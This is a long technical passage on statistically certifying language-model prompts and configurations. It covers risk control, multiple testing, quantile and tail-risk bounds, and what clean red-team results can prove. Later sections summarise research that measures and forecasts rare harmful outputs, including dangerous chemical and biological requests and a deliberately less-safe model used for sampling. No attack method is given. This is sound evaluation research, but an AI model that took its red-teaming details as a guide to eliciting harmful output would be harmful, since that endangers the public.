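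The cleanest remedy is to write, compare and choose prompts on data kept separate from the certification data. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) has developers of multi-stage language model systems fix one complete configuration before they open the certification data. Suppose the company uses 500 queries to choose a single prompt and the other 500 to certify it. The exact test then allows 38 failures in 500, or 7.6%. Bonferroni on all 1,000 queries allows 7.3% for 20 candidates and 6.4% for 1,000 candidates. Splitting the data therefore allows a higher failure rate here, and the advantage grows with the number of candidates, provided that 500 queries are enough to find a good prompt. If the chosen prompt fails the test, however, the company has no second candidate to fall back on.

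The engineer can also reuse the calibration set if she learns very little from it. Suppose she writes ten prompts, one after another, and learns only whether each one passed. Her first prompt is fixed, her second can take two forms, her third four, and so on, so at most 1,023 prompts could arise. A Bonferroni correction over all 1,023 is valid and still allows 64 failures in 1,000. But the number of possible prompts roughly doubles with each further round, so the correction becomes stricter as the search gets longer.

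CRISP, one of the two methods that Jawad and colleagues propose, limits this effect with a reusable holdout. For each new prompt, the algorithm first computes an upper bound on the risk from the training data. If this training bound is above α, the algorithm rejects the prompt without using the calibration set. Otherwise it computes a similar bound from the calibration set. If the calibration bound is lower than the training bound, the algorithm reports only that the training bound passed the check. If not, it reports a rounded calibration estimate and uses up part of a budget, and the search ends when the budget runs out. Successful checks reveal little about the calibration set, so the search can continue for many rounds.

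Jawad and colleagues compared CRISP with a fixed pool of 20 prompts, which they generated from training data and certified with Bonferroni and exact binomial bounds. The comparison covered 12 settings, combining two models, two sets of attacks and three risk levels, with δ = 0.10. CRISP produced a certified prompt in all 12 settings and the fixed pool in 8. Every certified prompt stayed within its risk limit on separate test data. CRISP's adaptive search did not always find the more useful prompt. In one setting with a 10% limit on missed attacks, its prompt let through only 58% of harmless inputs, compared with 84% for the prompt from the fixed pool.

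### Several limits at once and Pareto testing

The company may want to limit more than one risk, for example the average loss and the share of legitimate requests that the chatbot refuses. The null hypothesis for a prompt becomes "at least one risk exceeds its limit". To test it, the company computes a p-value for each risk and uses the largest as the combined p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, some risk l exceeds its limit, and the p-value for l is at most u with probability at most u. The combined p-value is at least as large as the p-value for l, so it is also at most u with probability at most u. It is therefore valid, and the company doesn't have to divide δ by the number of risks. A prompt with p-values of 0.000004 for average loss and 0.03 for refusals has a combined p-value of 0.03, so it fails under Bonferroni with 20 candidates.

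Controlling one risk can leave another uncontrolled. In a wireless-scheduling experiment with delay limits for two classes of users, Farzaneh and Simeone found that settings certified for only one class exceeded the other class's limit in 83% or 87% of runs, depending on which class they protected.

Demanding several things at once makes good candidates rarer, and a long list makes each test stricter. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, address both problems by splitting the calibration data in two:

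1. On the first part, estimate every risk and every other quantity of interest, such as cost. Keep only the candidates on the *Pareto frontier*, those for which no other candidate improves one quantity without making another worse.
2. Still on the first part, compute the combined p-value of each remaining candidate and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. On the second part, compute new p-values and apply fixed-sequence testing in that order.
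4. Among the certified candidates, deploy the one with the lowest cost, or the best value of whatever the user did not limit.

Sorting by p-value is valid here because the p-values that determine the order are computed on different data from those used in the test. Given the first part of the data, the list and its order are fixed, so the earlier proof applies unchanged.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a language model for classifying text. Three thresholds determined how many words, layers and attention heads (parallel units within a layer) the model skipped to save computation, giving 6,480 configurations. On five tasks, they limited the loss of accuracy and minimized computation. Of the methods that controlled the risk, Pareto testing found the configurations that needed the least computation. An earlier method from Angelopoulos and colleagues also splits the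 data but orders candidates by p-value alone, so it can use up its tests on configurations that are equally accurate but need more computation. Choosing the configuration with the least computation that met the limit on the sample, with no statistical correction, broke the limit more often than the permitted 10%.

The company can also use a mixture of certified prompts, sending each query to one of them at random. The mixture's average loss is a weighted average of the prompts' average losses, so it is at most α whenever theirs are. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an extension of Pareto testing that also uses a graph of prior knowledge about which prompts are more reliable.

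### Controlling the false discovery rate instead

With hundreds of candidates, a user might accept a few mistakes in the certified set. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of unacceptable candidates among the certified ones, counted as zero when the set is empty. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls this rate at δ when the p-values are independent. It sorts the p-values in increasing order, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kδ/K, and certifies the first k candidates. Because the threshold rises with k, the procedure often certifies many more candidates than Bonferroni.

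If the company picked one of the certified prompts at random, the probability of deploying an unacceptable one would equal the false discovery rate. But the company will want the best certified prompt, and choosing that way can make the probability much higher. Suppose it has 200 prompts, of which 100 are clearly acceptable and 100 have a risk just above the limit, with independent errors. At δ = 0.05, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure certifies the 100 good prompts and, on average, two or three bad ones, for a false discovery rate of about 2.5%. In about 93% of calibrations, though, it certifies at least one bad prompt. The bad prompts may also be the most helpful, since less cautious prompts may answer more questions. If so, a company that deploys the most helpful certified prompt will deploy an unacceptable one about 93% of the time. Controlling the family-wise error rate keeps this probability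 at or below 5%, however the company chooses among the certified prompts.

The independence assumption is also doubtful when the company tests all prompts on the same queries. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure allows any kind of dependence, but it divides δ by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 3.6 for 20 candidates. A prompt that passes alone then needs a p-value below 0.0007, compared with 0.0025 under Bonferroni, and the thresholds become more lenient than Bonferroni's only when at least four prompts pass together. The procedure also gives a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni. False discovery rate control makes more sense for screening a large pool of prompts when the company will retest the prompts that pass on fresh queries.

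## Bounds on quantiles and on the average of the worst losses

The testing procedures of the previous section work for any risk that has a valid p-value, but the examples so far limited only the average loss. A limit on the average can still allow frequent bad outcomes. Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate this with a wireless scheduler and a limit of 10 milliseconds on packet delay. The configuration they certified for average delay met the limit on average, but more than 10% of its packets exceeded it. When they certified the 90th percentile of the delay instead, at least 90% of packets met the limit, and the average delay was also lower.

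### Quantiles and the risks built from them

Let L be the loss of one prompt on a random query. Its *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), F(x) = P(L ≤ x), is the share of queries with a loss of at most x. The *quantile function* reverses this relationship:

F⁻¹(p) = inf{ x : F(x) ≥ p }.

It gives the smallest loss that at least a share p of queries do not exceed. The value at risk (VaR) at level β is F⁻¹(β), and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the quantiles above β:

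CVaR_β = 1/(1 − β) · ∫_β^1 F⁻¹(p) dp.

Both are special cases of a weighted average of quantiles,

R_ψ(F) = ∫_0^1 ψ(p)·F⁻¹(p) dp,

where the weight ψ(p) is never negative and integrates to 1. Such an average is a *quantile-based risk measure*.

| Risk | Weight ψ(p) |
|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 everywhere |
| VaR at β | all weight at p = β |
| CVaR at β | 1/(1 − β) for p ≥ β, otherwise 0 |
| VaR interval from β₁ to β₂ | 1/(β₂ − β₁) between β₁ and β₂, otherwise 0 |

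The VaR interval is useful when the company cares about a high quantile but cannot say exactly which one.

These measures add little when every loss is 0 or 1. A prompt with failure rate R has a CVaR of R/(1 − β), or 1 if that is smaller, so a limit on the CVaR is just a limit on the failure rate. At β = 0.95, a 6% failure rate gives a CVaR of 1. The rest of this section therefore assumes graded losses, such as the reviewers' partial scores.

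### Bounding a single quantile

The VaR at level β is at most α exactly when no more than a share 1 − β of queries have a loss above α. The company can therefore count the queries with a loss above α and apply the exact binomial test from the section on average loss. For β = 0.95, 1,000 queries and δ = 0.05, a prompt passes if at most 38 queries have a loss above α.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the VaR itself. With 95% probability, the VaR at β = 0.95 is no larger than the 39th largest of the 1,000 losses. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts, the bound is the 32nd largest. The bound doesn't require an upper limit on the loss, so it also works for quantities such as delay or cost.

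The CVaR has no such shortcut, because it depends on how large the losses beyond the quantile are.

### One bound on the distribution covers every risk

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) first bounds the whole loss distribution, then derives bounds on the risks from it. Suppose the company computes from its calibration set a function G that, with probability at least 1 − δ, lies on or below the true CDF F everywhere. Then, with at least the same probability, R_ψ(G) is an upper bound on R_ψ(F) for every weight ψ at once.

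Suppose G(x) ≤ F(x) for every x. Whenever G(x) ≥ p, F(x) ≥ p too, so the set {x : G(x) ≥ p} is contained in {x : F(x) ≥ p}. The smallest element of a subset cannot be below the smallest element of the full set, so G⁻¹(p) ≥ F⁻¹(p) for every p. Multiplying both sides by ψ(p), which is never negative, and integrating gives R_ψ(G) ≥ R_ψ(F).

The only random event in this argument is that G lies on or below F. If it does, the bounds on the average, the VaR at every level and the CVaR at every level hold simultaneously. The company can therefore choose which of these risks to report after looking at the data.

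To build G, sort the calibration losses from smallest to largest: X₍₁₎ ≤ X₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍ₙ₎. If F is continuous, F(L) has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so F(X₍ᵢ₎) behaves like U₍ᵢ₎, the i-th smallest of n independent uniform draws. If F has jumps, F(X₍ᵢ₎) tends to be larger, which only makes the bound safer. The problem no longer involves the unknown distribution. It is enough to find increasing numbers b₁ to bₙ with

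P( U₍ᵢ₎ ≥ bᵢ for every i ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With at least the same probability, F(X₍ᵢ₎) ≥ bᵢ for every i. The function G is then a staircase. It equals 0 below the smallest loss, rises to bᵢ at the i-th smallest, and reaches 1 only at the maximum possible loss. The resulting bound is a weighted sum of the sorted losses:

R⁺ = Σ X₍ᵢ₎ · ∫_{bᵢ₋₁}^{bᵢ} ψ(p) dp, for i = 1 to n + 1,

with b₀ = 0, bₙ₊₁ = 1 and X₍ₙ₊₁₎ = 1, the maximum loss. The last term matters most for the CVaR. It assigns a loss of 1 to a share 1 − bₙ of all queries, even if no query in the sample had a loss near 1.

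### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov band

The simplest choice subtracts the same amount everywhere: bᵢ = i/n − ε, or 0 if that is negative. An inequality of Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, in its sharpest form, states that the observed CDF exceeds the true one by more than ε at some point with probability at most exp(−2nε²), provided that this value is at most 1/2. Setting it equal to δ gives

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

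the same margin as in Hoeffding's inequality. For the average loss, this band is never worse than Hoeffding's bound. With 60 failures in 1,000 both give 0.0987, so bounding the other quantile-based risks as well costs nothing extra.

The band is nearly useless in the tail. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.039, so the band allows 3.9% of queries to have a loss above any in the sample, and the bound assigns them the maximum loss of 1. For β = 0.95 the tail is only 5% of queries, so about 77% of it is assigned a loss of 1, and the bound on the CVaR is at least 0.77 even if every observed loss is 0. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts, ε rises to 0.055, which is more than the entire tail, so the bound is 1 for every prompt regardless of its scores.

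### The Berk-Jones band

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov band uses the same allowance for every order statistic, even though they differ in precision. The i-th smallest of n uniform draws, U₍ᵢ₎, has a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution. With 1,000 draws, the 500th smallest has a standard deviation of 0.016, while the largest has a mean of 0.999 and a standard deviation of 0.001. An allowance of 0.039 is therefore about 2.4 standard deviations for the 500th smallest and 39 for the largest.

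The Berk-Jones statistic, from 1979, puts all order statistics on the same footing. For each i it computes the probability that a Beta(i, n − i + 1) variable is at or below the observed U₍ᵢ₎, and it takes the smallest of these n probabilities. To turn the statistic into a band:

1. Choose a small probability s.
2. Set each bᵢ to the s-quantile of Beta(i, n − i + 1), so that each order statistic falls below its own limit with probability s.
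3. Adjust s until the probability that at least one of them does so equals δ.

Software can compute the probability in step 3 exactly. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, s is about 0.001, much larger than the Bonferroni value of δ/n = 0.00005, because neighboring order statistics are correlated. At the largest observed loss, bₙ = s^(1/n) ≈ 0.993, so the bound assigns the maximum loss to about 0.7% of queries instead of 3.9%.

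A user who cares only about the tail can get a still tighter bound. Snell and colleagues' truncated version drops the lower order statistics, which don't affect the quantiles above β, and takes the minimum over the rest. Because the minimum covers fewer order statistics, s can be larger and the band lies closer to the observed distribution in the tail. But the band gives only trivial bounds on lower quantiles. A two-sided truncation also drops the highest order statistics and suits a VaR interval.

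Suppose a prompt has a loss of 0.08 on all 1,000 queries, like prompt A in the first section. For β = 0.95, the table shows the share of the tail that each band counts at the maximum loss and the resulting bound on the CVaR. The Berk-Jones figures are approximate.

| Band | Share at maximum, one prompt | CVaR bound, one prompt | Share at maximum, 20 prompts | CVaR bound, 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
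| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 77% | 0.79 | 100% | 1 |
| Berk-Jones | 14% | 0.21 | 20% | 0.27 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones | 10% | 0.17 | 16% | 0.23 |

Even the best of these bounds is about twice the observed value of 0.08, and most of that gap is unavoidable. A prompt with a loss of 1 on 0.3% of queries and 0.08 on the rest has a CVaR of 0.135, yet about 5% of its calibration sets would contain no queries with a loss of 1 and would look exactly like this one. So no distribution-free bound with δ = 0.05 can be below about 0.135 for these data.

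A company that needs only the CVaR can reach this floor without a band. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, use a standard formula for the CVaR:

CVaR_β = min over ρ of { ρ + E[max(L − ρ, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

Any value of ρ fixed in advance gives an upper limit on the CVaR, and the only unknown in that limit is an ordinary average. If the company had chosen ρ = 0.08 from earlier data, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound on that average would give a CVaR bound of 0.135. To bring the bound down to 0.10, the company would need about 2,750 queries, all with a loss of 0.08. A badly chosen ρ gives a looser bound. The result covers one risk at one level.

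### Choosing a configuration by its tail

With a Bonferroni correction, the bands for all the prompts hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the company can deploy the prompt with the lowest bound on whichever risk it prefers. The other testing procedures also apply, because Farzaneh and Simeone prove that any family of upper bounds yields a p-value, the smallest failure probability at which the bound drops to α. A company with a natural order for testing its prompts could therefore use fixed-sequence testing on the CVaR.

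Snell and colleagues compared the bands on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. A trained model scored each kind of object and listed those whose scores passed a threshold. The loss combined missed objects with wrongly listed ones. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 500 photographs to choose among 500 thresholds, with δ = 0.05, and then measured the CVaR at β = 0.9 on another 1,500 photographs.

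| Band | Guaranteed CVaR | CVaR on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Berk-Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The first guarantee is weak for the same reason as in the company's case. With 500 photographs and a correction for 500 thresholds, ε is 0.096, which is 96% of a tail that holds 10% of the photographs. The three methods chose thresholds that performed almost equally well, so the better bands mainly improved the guarantee the user could give. This matters a great deal to a company with a fixed limit α, because it deploys nothing if no bound falls below α.

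Even the tightest guarantee was twice the actual CVaR, and the CVaR exceeded its guarantee in none of the 1,000 trials, although δ allows 5%. Part of this slack comes from the Bonferroni correction, which is conservative here because neighboring thresholds produce nearly the same losses. But slack remained when Snell and colleagues fixed a single threshold in advance on two other data sets and bounded a VaR interval. The truncated bands rose above the true CDF at some point in up to 4.3% of trials, close to the permitted 5%, while the bounds on the interval failed in at most 0.5%. A band can be too high at one point without making the bound on an average over many quantiles too low.

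The choice of target affects the result more on some tasks than on others. For a model that labels emotions in Reddit comments, choosing the threshold with the lowest Berk-Jones bound on the average gave guarantees of 0.147 for the average and 0.700 for the CVaR. Choosing by the CVaR bound instead gave 0.241 and 0.570. On MS-COCO, the same switch moved the guarantees by only about 0.02. The bounds on all four risks in the comparison came from the same bands, so a user can look at such a trade-off before choosing without invalidating any of the bounds.

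Some users shortlist configurations before examining their full loss distributions. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, compute bands for these distributions that account for choosing the shortlist from the same data. They limit the *false coverage rate*, the expected share of shortlisted configurations whose true CDF leaves its band at some point. In one experiment, a Qwen model turned plain-language questions into database queries under 43 decoding configurations, which varied in temperature and in the number of attempts and revisions. Using 50 questions, they shortlisted the 30 configurations with the lowest average loss and limited the false coverage rate to 10%.

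Their formula gives a band that extends 0.246 on either side of the observed CDF. Splitting the data, with 30 questions for the shortlist and 20 for the bands, widens this to 0.274, and their experiments likewise found lower guaranteed losses without the split. An ordinary Bonferroni correction over all 43 configurations gives 0.260, only slightly wider than 0.246, and it limits the probability that any band is wrong. With the new method, as with the false discovery rate, the configuration that looks best on the shortlist may be the one whose band is wrong. The new method has a larger advantage over Bonferroni when there are thousands of candidates.

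### Occupancy-based control

The MS-COCO guarantees above date from 2022. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that bounding one chosen risk directly, instead of the whole distribution, leaves much less slack.

Their method considers the losses on m future examples. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins, and each future loss falls into one of them. If all n + m losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every possible list of bin counts is equally likely. With two calibration losses and two future losses there are six lists, each with probability 1/6. In particular, both future losses exceed everything in the calibration set with probability 1/6. The method then works as follows:

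1. Draw a list of bin counts at random, with all lists equally likely.
2. Move every future loss up to the top of its bin and compute the chosen risk, such as the CVaR, from the resulting m losses.
3. Repeat many times and take the (1 − δ)-quantile of the computed risks as the upper bound.
4. Choose the least conservative threshold whose bound is at most α.

Shi and colleagues tested this on MS-COCO with 200 calibration photographs and 500 test photographs, using the share of missed objects as the loss, α = 0.4 and δ = 0.10. For the CVaR at β = 0.8, the average gap between the limit and the risk on the test photographs was 0.325 with the truncated Berk-Jones method and 0.082 with the new method. For a VaR interval from 0.85 to 0.95, the new method reduced the gap from 0.309 to 0.066. The tighter limit also made the output more useful, reducing the average number of labels per photograph from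 6.8 to 3.3 in the CVaR experiment.

The target was for the risk to stay within the limit in at least 90% of trials. It did so in 96% of trials for the CVaR and 90% for the VaR interval, compared with 100% for the truncated Berk-Jones method. A 2025 method based on a normal approximation met the CVaR limit in only 84% of trials. For the company's 1,000 losses of 0.08, the occupancy bound approaches the floor calculated above, 0.135, as the number of future queries grows.

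Unlike the earlier bands, the new method bounds the risk on a particular batch of m future examples. This risk approaches the population risk as m grows. Step 4 requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more conservative, so it does not apply to 20 unrelated prompts. The company could instead compute a separate bound for each prompt, with failure probability δ/20.

Shi and colleagues state that their guarantee holds in finite samples for every quantile-based risk, but their proof appears to establish it only for a single quantile. The lists of bin counts are equally likely before anyone sees the calibration losses, but the proof ranks the lists by the risk they produce, which depends on those losses. The argument works for the VaR because the ranking is the same whatever the losses are. For the CVaR, the ranking can change from one calibration set to another, and the proof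 does not account for this. Until someone proves the CVaR guarantee, the evidence for it is experimental, and Berk-Jones is the better choice for a user who needs a proven bound.

### Dispersion and differences between groups

A company may also want to know how unevenly its chatbot's failures fall on its users. The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality, compares the losses of two random queries, L and L′:

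Gini = E|L − L′| / (2·E[L]) = ∫_0^1 2p·F⁻¹(p) dp / ∫_0^1 F⁻¹(p) dp − 1.

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every query has the same loss and approaches 1 when a few queries account for nearly all of the total loss. Prompts A and B from the first section have the same average loss, but their Gini coefficients are 0 and 0.92.

An upper bound on the ratio requires both a lower and an upper bound on the CDF F, because the quantile function appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The lower bound on F limits how large the quantiles in the numerator can be, and the upper bound limits how small those in the denominator can be. Deng and colleagues obtain the upper bound on F by reversing the sign of every loss. This turns the largest loss into the smallest, so a lower bound on the CDF of the reversed losses gives an upper bound for the original ones: F(x) ≤ 1 − bₙ₋ᵢ for x between X₍ᵢ₎ and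 X₍ᵢ₊₁₎.

They suggest that this avoids dividing δ between the two sides. But their lemma proves only that each side holds on its own with probability 1 − δ, so the probability that at least one fails may be as high as 2δ. Computing each side with δ/2 restores the intended guarantee. For prompt A's 1,000 losses of 0.08 and δ = 0.05, Berk-Jones bands then give an upper bound of about 0.18 on the Gini coefficient. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov band gives a value above 1, which is uninformative because the coefficient cannot exceed 1.

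The Gini coefficient needs to be considered together with the average loss. A prompt that fails completely on 1% of queries has a coefficient of 0.99, while one that fails completely on half of them has a coefficient of 0.5, so minimizing the coefficient alone would favor the worse prompt. In an experiment on recognizing genetic treatments from images of cells, Deng and colleagues minimized a bound on the average loss plus 0.2 times the Gini coefficient. The losses of the configuration they selected were more evenly distributed than those of the configuration with the lowest bound on the average.

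The same bands also bound the *Atkinson index*, another measure of inequality. For a parameter a between 0 and 1, it equals 1 − (E[L^(1−a)])^(1/(1−a)) / E[L]. Since L^(1−a) rises with L, the company can again bound the numerator and denominator separately. A single pair of bands covers all values of a in this range.

These measures don't require any information about who the users are. If the company knows which group each query comes from, it can compare groups directly. Suppose its bounds put the average loss between 0.04 and 0.08 for English queries and between 0.05 and 0.12 for Spanish ones. The difference is then at most 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. In general, if a risk lies between l₁ and u₁ in one group and between l₂ and u₂ in another, the absolute difference is at most the larger of |u₁ − l₂| and |u₂ − l₁|. All four bounds must hold at once, so the company has to divide δ among the groups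 as well.

Small groups make it difficult to compare losses between groups. Deng and colleagues chose among 50 versions of a classifier for toxic online comments and bounded the largest difference in median loss among four groups defined by race and gender. The loss was the squared error of the predicted probability, and they used a smoothed version of the median. With 100 comments per group, the observed difference was close to zero. The bound was 0.908 with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, 0.075 with Berk-Jones and 0.016 with a band fitted to the task.

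The fitting procedure uses part of the data to search for the numbers b₁ to bₙ that minimize the bound on the chosen risk while keeping the band valid with probability 1 − δ. The final bound is computed from the losses on the remaining data. Fitting helps less in the extreme tail. For the CVaR at β = 0.75 in one group of 100 comments, the bound was 0.912 with Berk-Jones, 0.864 with the truncated version and 0.855 with the fitted band. Only about 25 of the 100 comments lie in that tail, which is too few for any choice of band to give a tight bound.

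## What a finite sample can say about the worst case

The further out in the tail a risk lies, the fewer calibration queries bear on it, and beyond the largest observed loss there are none. Suppose that one of the company's prompts gives no dangerous advice in 1,000 test answers. The company would like to conclude that the prompt is safe even in the worst case, but "worst case" can mean at least four things:

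- the largest loss the chatbot could ever produce
- an extreme quantile, such as the loss that only one query in 1,000 exceeds
- the worst of many future responses, say the next million
- the risk for the worst-off group of users, or under the worst distribution of queries

### The largest possible loss

Let M be the largest loss that the prompt can produce with positive probability. Suppose a formula computes a bound U from n losses and guarantees P(M ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution of losses between 0 and 1. Take any such distribution F, for example one in which every loss is 0. Now change it slightly so that the loss is 1 with probability ε and otherwise comes from F. Under the changed distribution M = 1, so the formula must return a value below 1 with probability at most δ.

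With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, however, none of the n draws comes from the added part, and the sample then has the same distribution as a sample from F. Therefore

(1 − ε)ⁿ · P_F(U < 1) ≤ δ.

This holds for every positive ε, so P_F(U < 1) ≤ δ. Even if the chatbot never made a mistake, a valid formula would have to return 1 for at least 95% of calibration sets. The company may as well report 1 every time, which requires no data because the loss can't exceed 1.

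A larger sample doesn't help, because the argument works for every n. A failure with probability 1 in 100,000 is absent from 1,000 queries 99% of the time, and from 100,000 queries 37% of the time. A useful limit on the largest loss has to come from the design of the system. For example, if the chatbot can issue refunds but other software rejects any above $200, no single refund can exceed $200.

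### A failure rate after no failures

The company can still limit how often an unseen failure occurs. After n queries without a failure, the exact binomial bound is the rate at which the chance of n successes in a row falls to δ, so

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

For δ = 0.05 the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Queries, all without failure | Bound for one prompt | Bound for each of 20 prompts | Failures per million uses at the one-prompt bound |
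|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.8% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.60% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.060% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0060% | 30 |

The Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts only doubles the bound, and correcting for 1,000 would roughly triple it. Sample size matters far more. A perfect score on 1,000 queries is compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to eight published test suites for language models, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A model that fails on one request in 1,000 would still get a clean result 59% of the time. A clean result is also weak evidence about whether a new model is safer than an old one, because it is 0.77 times as likely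 at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. Kaur recommends that developers publish the upper bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs.

### Extreme quantiles

The largest of n losses falls below the 0.999 quantile only if all n losses do, which happens with probability at most 0.999ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this probability can be as high as 37%. Lowering it to 5% takes 2,995 queries for one prompt, or 5,989 per prompt to cover 20 prompts at once. The prompts can share the same queries, but reviewers would have to score almost 120,000 answers.

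With 1,000 queries, the largest observed loss is a 95% upper confidence bound on the 0.997 quantile. It does not limit the loss in the remaining 0.3% of cases, so the CVaR bounds in the previous section assign the maximum possible loss to part of the tail.

### From one response to a million

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes the probability of failure in one use from the probability of getting through the next N uses without any failure. If each use fails independently with probability p, the expected number of failures is Np, and the chance of having none is (1 − p)^N. After n queries without a failure, the company can state with 95% confidence that this chance is at least

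δ^(N/n).

For N = n this is 5%. With 1,000 clean queries, the company can claim a 95% chance of no failures for at most the next 17 uses. To make the same claim for a million uses, it would need about 58 million clean queries.

A guarantee in expectation extends slightly further. If the n calibration losses and the next N losses are exchangeable, the largest of all n + N is equally likely to be in any position, so the probability that some future loss exceeds every calibration loss is at most N/(n + N). For n = 1,000, this bound stays below 5% for the next 52 queries. Over a million queries, if no two losses are equal, the chatbot has a 99.9% probability of producing at least one output with a higher loss than any in the calibration set.

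Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tests a new model by having it answer the latest message in real conversations with an earlier model. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior was about 0.003%, which is the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 conversations. They acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing one is about 10%, yet a billion real conversations would contain around 100 such failures.

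### The worst group

Suppose the 1,000 queries come from ten languages, 100 from each, and no answer fails. The bound for each language is 3.0%, and with 95% confidence it holds for the worst language too. This needs no correction for ten comparisons, because the worst language is one particular language, even if the company doesn't know which, and the bound for that language is too low with probability at most 5%. The largest of the ten bounds is at least as high as that one, so it also covers the worst language with 95% confidence.

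This works only for groups that the company can identify and sample. Kaur points out that a clean result under one distribution of queries places no limit on the failure rate under another. So without further assumptions, there is no useful bound on the failure rate under the worst of all possible distributions, including those an attacker might choose.

### Extrapolating the tail

A company that cannot collect millions of queries can instead assume something about the shape of the tail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict the worst result among tens of thousands of queries from a sample of a few hundred.

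They replace the pass/fail result for each query with its *elicitation probability*, the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behavior when it answers that query. Two queries may both produce a refusal in testing, although one would succeed once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. The method then has four steps:

1. For each of m evaluation queries, compute p and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
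2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share of all queries, S, that score above each one. For the i-th highest, this is about i/m.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting it back gives the forecast, p = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the line passes through that point with slope a = −4. The forecast for the worst of a million queries is then 29%. This forecast is very sensitive to the slope. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the best unbiased estimate of 1/|a| from ten points has a standard error of one third of its value. Moving the estimate down or up by one standard error changes the forecast to 11% or 50%.

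Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological tasks, with 100,000 generated queries for each. For each query, they measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across four Claude models, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Their forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time.

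It was too low 34% of the time, much better than the 72% for the normal distribution, but an upper bound with δ = 0.05 can be too low at most 5% of the time. The method gives a best guess, so the company could not use it in place of R⁺ to certify a prompt.

The probability of one fixed sentence is also only a rough measure of harm, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a query. They draw answers from a version of the model they made less safe, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This technique, *importance sampling*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly.

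The gain matters because these probabilities can be tiny. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, but 74% got at least one when it answered each request 10,000 times. Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests, and predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because the random split put paraphrases of the same request on both sides and the 70% was little more than twice as large as the sample used to predict it.

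Other researchers apply importance sampling to the queries themselves. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10 million ordinary samples, and sampling more often where failures are common greatly reduces that number. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, four steps with a probability of 10% each reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. Neither approach has to extrapolate a tail, but both need a distribution of prompts that the evaluator can sample at will, and the company has only 1,000 real queries and no formula for generating more. Eshra and colleagues construct an artificial distribution and warn that their results do not estimate how often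 a behavior occurs in deployment.

### What the extrapolation assumes

The method of Jones and colleagues reaches further because it assumes that ln S remains a straight line in ψ far beyond the data. They motivate this assumption with a theorem that the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three types of distribution, if it approaches any. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this scale. But the theorem describes a limit and doesn't establish how many queries are enough to get near it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, also note that ln S is not a straight line for a normal distribution, although the maximum of normal draws approaches the Gumbel distribution. If the true curve bends, the forecast can be too high or too low.

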